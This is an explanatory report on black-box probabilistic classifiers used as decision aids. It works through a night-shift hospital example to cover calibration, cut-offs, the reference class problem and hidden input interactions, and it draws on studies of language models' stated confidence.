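# Black-box probabilistic classifiers as decision aids: trust and accountability when the drivers of an option are hidden

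## What does the decision maker receive?

A decision aid is a computer system that proposes or ranks courses of action while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and armies to find vehicles in aerial images. Most recent systems use machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical function to records of past cases instead of writing rules by hand. The decision maker receives a short output, which may be a course of action, a classification or a place in a ranking. This report calls any of these an "option". The option often comes with a score, a number usually between 0 and 1.

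Many of these systems are black boxes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on scientific models, defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, although they cannot see why it produces those outputs. They therefore do not know the drivers of the option, which are the inputs, or combinations of inputs, that would alter the score or the option itself if changed.

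Suppose a doctor is covering several wards at night, and a patient who is not under the care of a specialist team has an abnormal blood test. The ward computer displays "Transfer to intensive care, 0.73." The doctor can read every entry in the patient's record, but does not know which entries mattered to the score or what would change the advice. A second blood test closer to normal might lower the score to 0.40, or only to 0.72. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a thesis on medical AI, quotes Nicholson Price's view that a physician in this position cannot verify the recommendation against their own expertise and can only accept it or not. This slightly overstates the problem, since the doctor can still examine the patient, repeat the test or telephone a colleague. The doctor would learn more about the patient this way, but not why the score was 0.73.

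### From the record to the line on the screen

The input to a probabilistic classifier is a list of numbers, *x*. For a patient, *x* holds age, pulse, the blood result, and a 1 or 0 for whether a specialist team is present. For an image, *x* would hold the value of every pixel. The label to predict, *y*, is 1 if the patient needed intensive care and 0 if not. The classifier is a function that turns *x* into a probability for each possible label, written f(x) = p(y|x), the probability of *y* given *x*.

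*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains to non-technical readers where such a function comes from. Engineers choose a template, which is a general form of function with adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose the template's detailed settings and a learning algorithm. They usually make these choices by hand and from prior knowledge of the problem. The algorithm then adjusts only the parameters, until the function's predictions come as close as possible to the known outcomes of past cases, the training data. The engineers measure performance on cases they held back, and assume that future cases will resemble them.

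The usual template today is the neural network, which chains many small functions together in layers, so that the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. Suppose the hospital's network had only two inputs. Let *b* be the number of steps by which the blood result exceeds the normal range, and let *s* be 1 if a specialist team is looking after the patient and 0 if not. The first layer computes two intermediate values:

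A = max(0, b − s)

B = max(0, b + s − 1)

The second layer combines them, and a last function squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

z = 1.5A − B − 1

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the patient on the ward, b = 2 and s = 0. That gives A = 2 and B = 1, so z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The weights, such as the 1.5, came from the fitting, not from a clinician. Anyone can check this network by hand, but it is already hard to say what B means in medical terms. A working network may have hundreds of inputs and millions of parameters.

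Someone has to turn the score into an option by setting a cut-off above which the system displays "transfer". If the cut-off were 0.75 instead of 0.70, the doctor would see nothing on the screen and this patient would stay on the ward with the same score. The hospital could instead display a ranking, for example of the five patients with the highest scores, but this patient's place would then depend partly on how ill the other patients were that night.

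Stadelmann and colleagues call machine learning a stochastic process, which can mislead, because an ordinary classifier with fixed parameters returns 0.73 every time the doctor enters the same record. Chance enters through the sample of past cases the engineers happened to have, and through the output, which is a probability, so the case may still turn out otherwise. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the effect of the sample by fitting a curve to eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The fitted curve nearly matches the true one where the points are close together but diverges from it where there is a gap, and the function still returns a value there, with nothing to mark it as a guess. A patient with a rare combination of conditions may fall in such a gap and receive a score that looks like any other. Methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs exist, but existing systems often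 lack them, according to the same paper, although it gives no count.

Small error rates also add up. In one of the paper's examples, a visual inspection system classified 95 per cent of single images correctly, but a whole item could need up to 30 images. For an item that needs 30, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent, and the chance would be lower if they clustered on difficult items. A hospital that rescores each patient every hour has a similar problem, because even a fairly accurate system can produce many wrong scores each night.

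### Narrow and broad systems

The hospital's classifier is narrow because it answers one question with a fixed set of labels. A classifier that decides whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank is narrow in the same way. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a study of AI in decisions about going to war, places vehicle detection at the bottom of a scale. Higher up are systems that look for patterns in enemy movements or communications, work that trained analysts would otherwise do. At the top are systems that take in a broad range of data and produce probable scenarios, perhaps with recommended courses of action, which is the work of senior analysts.

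Wood and Rebera (2026) recount in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that most deployed systems were narrow until 2022. The launch of ChatGPT that November turned attention to general-purpose language models. A language model is also a fitted function, but its *y* is the next word of a text, so its probabilities concern words. A plan it recommends is a long series of these predictions. If it writes "73 per cent" beside the plan, that figure is normally more predicted text, and nobody should read it as the output of a classifier fitted to the outcomes of similar plans.

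Stadelmann and colleagues describe a user who told a language model that a surgeon, who is the boy's father, refuses to operate on his own son, and then asked who the surgeon was. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Its training text contained many copies of an old riddle in which that answer is correct, and the user's question was worded almost the same way. A single anecdote can't establish an error rate, especially for later models, but it shows that an answer can fit the pattern of past text and still contradict the user's question.

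The outputs also differ in how easily people can check them. Someone can inspect the vehicle to see whether it was a tank. Müller and colleagues point out that when a broad system recommends a pre-emptive strike, no one can establish afterwards what would have happened without it, so a wrong recommendation may never be discovered. The hospital line falls between the two. Its function only classifies, but its wording names an action, and once the doctor has transferred the patient, nobody will learn how that patient would have fared on the ward.

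### What the line leaves out

A classifier can only propose options it has labels for. Müller and colleagues observe that the technology built into a decision process sets the range of possibilities in advance. If the hospital's system has two labels, "transfer" and "stay", it will never display "repeat the blood test in an hour" or "ask the specialist team to come to the ward", even when one of them would be better. The doctor has to think of these options unprompted, while a definite proposal is already on the screen.

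Data may be missing from the case in hand or from the training set. *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a Just Security article on military decision aids, gives the example of an infrared satellite, whose images contain no colour information. If colour would separate a civilian object from a military one, the commander needs to know that the system had no colour data. The article also raises the question of how many pictures of children holding sticks were used to train a system that looks for people holding guns; there may have been none. On the ward, the equivalent gap could be a symptom that the patient mentioned to a nurse but nobody typed in.

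Data also become outdated. Engineers normally fix the parameters before a system goes into use, so the function does not change when conditions do. This is one cause of distribution shift. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a targeting aid that gives a site a high score because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, when the same pattern of activity now belongs to a civilian supply operation that started after the data were collected. An officer who knows the area could catch the error if they also know how old the data are.

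Every output also rests on assumptions. In a hand-written system, people can at least read them. Just Security describes a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military bases, so in mixed airspace the mark means little to someone who does not know the rule. A machine-learning system may apply a similar threshold because the threats in its training examples were fast-moving objects, but it has no written rule to look up.

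Other assumptions come from people at an earlier stage. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) traces the choices made in turning a real-world aim into a data set, then a mathematical problem, an algorithm and computer code. In studies of small loans in poor countries, somebody had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counted as consumption or investment. Somebody at the hospital, or at the company that supplied the system, likewise had to decide what "needed intensive care" would mean in the old records. It could mean that doctors transferred the patient or that the patient deteriorated, and the two definitions pick out different people. Even experts can miss errors in such choices. According to the same paper, the team behind *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 American election noticed some of its modelling errors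 only after publication and had to revise the model in public.

The cut-off is the hidden choice that matters most to the doctor, because it turned a number into an instruction. It reflects a judgement about how many unnecessary transfers are acceptable to catch one patient whom the ward would otherwise have missed. The supplier or a hospital committee may have set it, or it may be a default that no one has looked at since installation. The line "Transfer to intensive care, 0.73" shows neither the cut-off nor who chose it.

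### Why the route stays hidden

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Hatherley applies to medicine. The first is secrecy, when a developer withholds the training data or the model, usually to keep an advantage over competitors and occasionally to conceal misconduct. The second is lack of training. A doctor who has never programmed would not understand a model's code even with full access to it. The third is complexity. The model calculates over a very large number of dimensions, in steps that do not correspond to human reasoning, so even its builders, with full access and training, cannot explain how it reached a given output.

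The distinction matters because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point from Burrell and applies it to the regulation of AI. A purchase contract can require a supplier to open its files, and a course can teach doctors to read them, but neither does much about complexity. Secrecy is also sometimes worth keeping. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that borrowers can raise their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which leaves them no better able to repay. A lender that published its whole formula would encourage more of this.

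Lipton's main contribution is to define three kinds of transparency, the opposite of being a black box. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if mathematicians can prove things about its fitting procedure, for instance that it will settle on a single solution. The two-input network above is simulatable, but B makes it hard to call decomposable. Large neural networks lack all three kinds of transparency.

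Simpler types of model are not necessarily transparent. Lipton argues that a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, becomes unreadable when it has enough of them, and that its weights can be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of influenza risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Wood and Rebera draw a useful distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. Opacity in practice includes cases where an expert could in theory inspect a model but faces too many weights, or where engineers retrain the model every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. Opacity in principle means that no human is in a position to understand the system. Wood and Rebera go too far when they write that any system based on neural networks will be opaque in both senses.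 A network with two inputs is opaque in neither, and they allow elsewhere that small models may be transparent.

### Trust, reliance and accountability

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about the system. Trust is the willingness to rely on the system, and it is warranted when the system's reliability for the task at hand causes it. A tired doctor with little trust in the system may still act on its output and transfer the patient, because refusing would require a telephone call and a written justification. Another doctor may trust the system but keep the patient on the ward because no intensive care bed is free.

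Overall accuracy is not enough to decide how far to trust a model because, as Lipton notes, it also matters which cases the model gets right. If it fails mainly where doctors fail too, giving it control adds little risk, but if it misjudges patients any doctor would get right, someone needs to watch it. The night doctor does not know which kind of model the ward has.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The doctor may have to account for a decision to a senior colleague, the patient's family or a court. The doctor can report the displayed line, the score of 0.73 and what they found in the bedside examination, but not what in the record produced that score.

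## What does the probability beside an option mean?

The doctor can quote the 0.73 to a senior colleague, but its meaning is not obvious. If the supplier defined the label *y* as deterioration, the natural reading is that about 73 in 100 patients with this score deteriorate. Scores that match the frequencies in this way are calibrated. The network's arithmetic does not ensure calibration, since its last function would turn any number into a score.

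### Checking scores against outcomes

A classifier f is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p

In words, among all the cases that receive the score p, a share p turn out positive. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a similar definition for classifiers with many labels. They point out that no finite set of cases can confirm it, because scores vary continuously and an exact value may occur only once. Analysts therefore sort cases into bands of similar scores and compare the average score in each band with the share of positive outcomes. A plot of these pairs is called a reliability diagram, and for a calibrated classifier the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose the hospital does this for 200 past patients:

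| Score band | Patients | Average score | Deteriorated | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 100 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 60 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.60 | 40 | 0.73 | 29 | 0.725 | 0.005 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each band, is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.061. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap instead, which is 0.10 here. Neither figure shows whether the scores were too high, as in the lowest band, or too low, as in the middle one. Both also depend on where the analyst draws the bands.

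Scores can be calibrated and still be useless for making decisions. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of all days. These forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who always announces 0 or 100 per cent and is always right is also calibrated. The two differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to the cases that turn out positive. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second.

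Scores can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If the hospital halved every score, the patients would stay in the same order, so discrimination would not change, but the scores would no longer match the frequencies. *Calibration*, a paper on clinical prediction models, warns that risk estimates can be too high for all patients even when discrimination is good. It also cites reviews that found researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

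### From a probability to a choice

To choose between transfer and the ward, the hospital has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed deterioration costs 2 and a needless transfer costs 1, in whatever unit the hospital uses for harm, and a correct choice costs nothing. If the probability of deterioration is p, the expected costs are:

- transfer: 1 × (1 − p)
- stay: 2 × p

Transfer is better when 1 − p < 2p, or p > 1/3. More generally, the cut-off is the loss from a needless transfer divided by the sum of the losses from a needless transfer and a missed one. At a calibrated probability of 0.73, the expected loss is 0.27 for transferring the patient and 1.46 for keeping them on the ward, so transfer is clearly better.

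The same formula shows what judgement an existing cut-off implies. A cut-off of 0.70 makes sense only if a needless transfer is more than twice as bad as a missed deterioration (0.70 / 0.30 is about 2.3). That ratio could be reasonable on a night with one free bed but would be strange as a permanent policy. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reports that British guidelines recommend a risk model for deciding on statins, with a cut-off at a 10 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease. By the formula, this cut-off treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless prescription. The guidelines also describe the scores as approximate for an individual patient and tell clinicians to use them alongside their own judgement.

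Suppose a second hospital installs the same system, but only 30 in 100 of its patients with a score of 0.73 deteriorate. Transferring all 100 would mean 70 needless transfers, a total harm of 70 if each counts as 1. Keeping them all on the ward would mean 30 missed deteriorations, a total harm of 60 if each counts as 2. The right choice is now to keep them on the ward, although the screen shows the same line as at the first hospital.

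Such differences between hospitals are usual, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A model developed in a specialist hospital may give invalid risks at a regional one, or at a specialist hospital in another country. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, which used data from the HUNT study, a Norwegian health survey, the older Framingham model discriminated about as well as the newly developed models but overestimated the risk. Its net benefit, which credits true alarms and subtracts false ones weighted by the cut-off, was negative at higher predicted risks, so treating nobody would have been better than following the model there. A simple recalibration brought it close to the best of the new models.

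The harm a mistake would do also depends on the option. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an article by a military pilot and a data engineer, describes a soldier whose drone detects three men and gives a 59 per cent chance that they are hostile. The tablet offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike. If striking harmless people is ten times as bad as letting a hostile group approach, the cut-off for a strike is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Investigating further would do little harm, so 59 per cent is ample reason to do it.

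### Two calibrated models, one patient

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose 10 of 50 young patients deteriorate, and 30 of 50 old ones. A model that uses only age gives every young patient a probability of 0.2 and every old patient 0.6, and it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that, among the same 100 patients, 10 of the 50 with a normal blood test deteriorate, and 30 of the 50 with an abnormal one. A model that uses only the test, giving 0.2 for a normal result and 0.6 for an abnormal one, is also perfectly calibrated.

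The age model gives a young patient with an abnormal test a probability of 0.2, and the test model gives the same patient 0.6. With the cut-off at 1/3, the first figure would send the patient to the ward and the second to intensive care. A reliability diagram would not reveal an error in either model.

Neither score is uniquely the patient's real risk, because the share of patients who deteriorate depends on how they are grouped. A hospital with the full records can count how many young patients with abnormal tests deteriorated. Suppose there are 25 of them, and 25 patients in each of the other three combinations of age and test result. Given the totals, between 5 and 10 of the 25 could have deteriorated, a share between 0.2 and 0.4. That share may be above or below the cut-off, and the group could be split again by pulse, weight or family history.

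A person belongs to many groups in which an outcome occurs at different frequencies, and the frequencies do not determine which group to use. This is called the reference class problem. Dawid illustrates it with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics examination. His risk of failing could be the share of his other examinations that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are sensible, and they usually differ. Describing Karl in more detail does not reliably settle which one to use, because the group shrinks as the description becomes more exact, until only Karl is left.

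Dawid then reverses the approach, taking a forecaster's individual probabilities as given and asking what tests they should pass. Rain should fall on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. The forecasts should also match the frequencies on any set of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all such tests, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't fix a definite value for any single case. Nor can any general method guarantee forecasts that pass the tests. The theorem also makes risk relative to the information used, so it gives no reason to expect the age model and the test model to agree, since they use different information. Dawid writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things",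 though he still thinks that well-tested forecasts deserve some confidence.

Some writers on fairness have argued that if scores are calibrated within each social group, a given score means the same thing for any person, whatever their group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this infers a probability for an individual from a fact about a group, without any argument. The objection seems right, and the two models show why. Both would fail a stricter requirement called multicalibration, under which scores must be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Among the 50 patients with abnormal tests, for example, the age model's scores average 0.4, while 60 per cent deteriorate. But multicalibration cannot cover every possible group, since a detailed record defines more groups than there are patients.

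Medical researchers have found the same kind of disagreement in practice. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares models for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Models with similar discrimination gave the same people markedly different risks, partly because their calibration differed and partly because of the modelling technique itself. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* cites an earlier finding that two widely used heart-risk models, Framingham and QRISK2, differed considerably in whom they placed at high risk, despite comparable calibration and discrimination. The paper compares such a model to a blood pressure monitor that is right on average but makes systematic errors at certain times of day.

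### Forecasts and effects

The cut-off of 1/3 rested on the assumption that transfer prevents the harm. The score contains no information about whether it does. It is a forecast of what happens to similar patients under the care such patients received when the records were made.

If 100 patients with a calibrated score of 0.73 all stay on the ward, as they would have under past practice, 73 deteriorate. At a loss of 2 per deterioration, the total loss is 146. If they all move to intensive care, the 27 needless transfers add a loss of 1 each, and each deterioration that still happens adds 2. The transfers are therefore worthwhile only if they prevent at least 14 of the 73 deteriorations. If intensive care can't treat the patients' condition, the high score is a reason to worry about them but not to move them. Ranking by score would still put them ahead of a patient with a score of 0.40 and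 a treatable condition, who may gain far more from the last free bed.

Past care can also distort the forecast. If doctors used to notice a certain type of patient early and treat them well, few of those patients deteriorated, so the model gives that type a low risk score. Anyone who withdrew the early treatment because of the low score would put these patients back at risk.

The scores also become harder to check once doctors follow the system. Suppose transfers prevent 50 of the 73 deteriorations, so that 23 of the 100 patients deteriorate. In a routine check, a score of 0.73 beside a frequency of 0.23 would look like severe overconfidence, even though the score was right about the risk without transfer. If an engineer corrected the scores to match, they would fall below 1/3, and the next 100 patients would stay on the ward. To measure the effect of transfer, the hospital has to compare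 similar patients who did and did not move, ideally by assigning borderline cases at random. Without random assignment, it has to make assumptions about why doctors moved some patients and not others.

### Chance and ignorance

Two different situations can produce the same score. Imagine 100 patients who all receive 0.5, of whom 50 deteriorate. In the first situation, whether a patient deteriorates depends on events that nobody could foresee that night. In the second, 50 of the patients have an infection that the record does not mention, and exactly those 50 deteriorate. The scores are calibrated in both situations. Transferring everybody leads to 50 needless transfers in both, but in the second, a test for the infection would prevent all 50. The score does not help the doctor decide whether to order another test.

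Researchers often call chance in the world aleatoric uncertainty and a model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty, but the boundary between the two is not very firm. Dawid notes that even a coin toss might become predictable with enough detailed knowledge of the thumb, the coin, the table and the air. In his account, a probability between 0 and 1 can be valid in a fully deterministic world because it is relative to limited information. When information is added, the new forecasts spread out around the old ones. Among the cases that used to get 0.4, some now get a higher probability and some a lower one, with an average of 0.4.

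A model's probability can also be uncertain because the model was trained on too few cases. Shares of 73 in 100 and 8 in 11 both round to 0.73, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.64 to 0.81 for the first and about 0.43 to 0.90 for the second. A single score does not show this difference. Some methods, such as conformal prediction, show uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels instead of one.

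### How well neural networks are calibrated

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true of the networks then in use. On a set of images with 100 possible labels, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

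Guo and colleagues explain the overconfidence of large networks by how they are trained. Training reduces a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a large network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, it can reduce this penalty further only by moving its probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The extra confidence is unjustified on new cases, even though accuracy may still improve. In one training run, error on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse. Networks were less well calibrated when they were deeper, wider or trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these design choices caused the poor calibration.

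They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. The network computes its score from a number *z*, and temperature scaling first divides *z* by a constant T, which engineers choose using held-out cases. The ward patient had z = 1 and a score of 0.73. With T = 2, the score becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change classification accuracy. The paper examines networks both with and without the correction because differences in training time can otherwise hide trends between models.

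Temperature scaling would not correct the score at the second hospital. Dividing a positive *z* by any positive *T* leaves it positive, so the score stays above 0.5, whereas the observed frequency there was 0.30. An older method, Platt scaling, replaces *z* with *az* + *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.85, the patient's score falls to 0.30. To find *b*, the second hospital would need outcomes from its own patients, since all these methods assume that the cases used for the correction resemble future cases.

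### The confidence that language models state

When a language model writes "73 per cent" beside a plan, the figure is normally predicted text, but it could still track accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for answers and probabilities, then checking the answers. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, but 79 per cent of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

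To vary only the difficulty of the task, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death, and American life tables supplied the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2 per cent on average, but the correct figure was 9.6 per cent. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Overconfidence grows as tasks get harder, which helps to explain a more favourable result on Brazilian university entrance exams. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found accuracy above 90 per cent on these exams where models reported low uncertainty. It concluded that such reports allow reliable use in risky settings, but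 good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence for that.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25 per cent gives 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105, and five models did worse than honest guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and discrimination. The honest guesser and Dawid's owner of a crystal ball are both calibrated, yet one scores 0.1875 and the other 0.

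Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. For the 87 problems that remained after exclusions, the stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but the model produced 9. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714). It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75 per cent, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of them closely related, the strength of the ranking is uncertain. A mathematician with time for 17 problems could reasonably have started at the top of the list, but one who applied a cut-off of 1/3 would have attempted all 87.

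Other studies suggest why the stated figure is unreliable. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. Stated confidence shifted along stereotyped lines, while accuracy stayed the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the long lists of numbers that models compute while answering. One direction in these numbers carried well-calibrated information about whether the answer was correct, but the stated confidence followed a different direction, almost at right angles to it. A model may therefore contain a better estimate than the one it prints. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields and may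 change when a supplier updates the model, so a hospital would also have to repeat its checks.

### How people read the number

Even a calibrated probability can mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found in eight interviews that some chatbot users took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several participants changed their interpretation during the interview. An article in War on the Rocks predicts similar variation among soldiers, some of whom would treat 59 per cent as a coin toss and others as a near certainty.

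Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot answer, usually with a confidence indicator or a source. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high-confidence answers were rated 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and low-confidence answers 3.62. This difference is small, given that the percentage version of the indicator showed 85 for high confidence and 30 for low. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Trust fell somewhat more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, and they suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. This would be bad advice for a score that is compared with a cut-off, because a deliberately low probability would keep patients on the ward who ought to move.

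In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with the system more often when uncertainty was marked on single tokens, the words or word fragments of an answer, so more detail about uncertainty does not always make people more careful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how people judge answers when they see an explanation but no number. The internal probabilities of three models, now old, separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, as in "I am not sure", people were better at judging the model's answers,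 but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

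## What is missing when the drivers are not understood?

If the score is calibrated, the doctor who reads 0.73 knows how often patients with that score deteriorate. The doctor still doesn't know the score's sensitivity to each input, which is how much, and in which direction, the score would change if that input changed and the rest stayed fixed.

### How a score responds to its inputs

A simpler formula than the two-layer network is enough to show the problem. Let *a* be 1 if the blood test is abnormal and 0 if it is normal, and let *b* now be 1 if a specialist team is looking after the patient and 0 if not. The score is

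score = σ(−2 + 3a + 3b − 5ab)

where σ(z) is the logistic function, the last step of the network. The patient on the ward has an abnormal test and no specialist team, so z = −2 + 3 = 1 and the score is again 0.73. There are four possible scores:

| | No specialist team (b = 0) | Specialist team (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood test (a = 0) | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Abnormal blood test (a = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

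The sensitivity to one input is the difference in score between two cells that differ only in that input. Without a specialist team, an abnormal test raises the score by 0.61, from 0.12 to 0.73. With a team, it lowers the score by 0.46, from 0.73 to 0.27. For a continuous input, such as pulse, the sensitivity is the slope of the score at the patient's current values. That slope varies between patients even in a formula without the *ab* term, because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to *z* moves a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98.

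Inputs can also act jointly. The abnormal test alone adds 3 to *z*, and so does the team alone. Someone who knew only this would expect the two together to add 6, giving a score of σ(4), or 0.98. The actual score is 0.27, because the term −5ab applies only when both are present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and changing one input at a time from a single starting point cannot reveal it. A small table can hold the four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs, but 30 such inputs have more than a billion combinations.

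A supplier may instead describe sensitivity across the whole range of cases, usually as an average. Suppose half of all patients are under a specialist team, whatever their test result. The average effect of an abnormal test is then (0.61 − 0.46) / 2, or about 0.07. The supplier could truthfully report that the test hardly matters on average, although it moves every patient's score up or down by at least 0.46. If only one patient in ten were under a team, the same formula would give an average effect of about 0.50. A ranking of "important inputs" therefore depends on the population as well as the model, and a hospital with different patients would need its own.

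### What the doctor cannot do

Whether the hospital sets the cut-off at 0.70 or 1/3, the system proposes a transfer only for the two combinations that score 0.73. Either of two changes alone would reverse the proposal for the patient on the ward. The score would fall to 0.12 if a repeat blood test came back normal, and to 0.27 if a specialist team took the patient on. If both happened, the score would return to 0.73 and the system would propose the transfer again. A doctor who sees only the displayed line cannot tell the nurse which of these developments to report, or predict what the screen would show after them.

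The doctor also can't tell which entries are worth checking. Suppose the specialists took over the patient's care at ten o'clock, but at midnight the record still shows no team. With the correct entry, the score would be 0.27 and the patient would stay on the ward. The doctor may even have met the specialists at the bedside, but would have no reason to connect that with the score. Some entries in a long record are always out of date, and nobody can verify all of them during a night shift. A doctor who knew which two mattered could check them in a minute.

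A doctor who does not know what drives the score may also have difficulty using new information. Suppose a nurse mentions that the patient seems confused. If confusion is not among the model's inputs, the doctor should treat it as further evidence on top of the 0.73. If another nurse entered it an hour ago and the model uses it, the score already includes it, and the doctor would be counting it twice. Waiting for a repeat blood test can be sensible when a normal result would reverse the option, but there is much less reason to wait if the score barely depends on the result. The result may also move the score in a surprising direction. For a patient with an abnormal test and a specialist team, a normal repeat would raise the score from 0.27 to 0.73, and a doctor who did not know about the interaction would probably suspect a fault.

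Finally, the doctor can't foresee where the system will fail. Suppose the specialists don't work at weekends, but the record still lists patients under their care. On Saturday, one of these patients with an abnormal test will still have a score of 0.27, although nobody is giving the treatment that low score depends on. Someone who knew the team was a driver could have predicted this error from the staff rota, while others could detect it only from patients' outcomes.

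### How past treatment can reverse an effect

Ordinary hospital practice could explain why the presence of a specialist team raises one patient's score and lowers another's. Suppose specialists take on patients with normal blood tests only when a senior doctor has noticed something worrying that nobody recorded. For these patients, *b* = 1 is a sign of hidden illness, and many of them deteriorate. Patients with abnormal tests go to the specialists routinely, if there is room, and early treatment prevents many of them from deteriorating. The formula can be correct about both groups, but it doesn't show whether *b* = 1 is a sign of illness or a cause of recovery.

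The difference matters when someone acts on the score. If a manager sent the team elsewhere, a patient with an abnormal test would score 0.73, but the real risk could be higher if the specialists had been choosing the worst cases. For a patient with a normal test, the score would fall to 0.12, but the hidden illness would remain. Even a doctor who knew the whole formula would need medical knowledge to use it safely.

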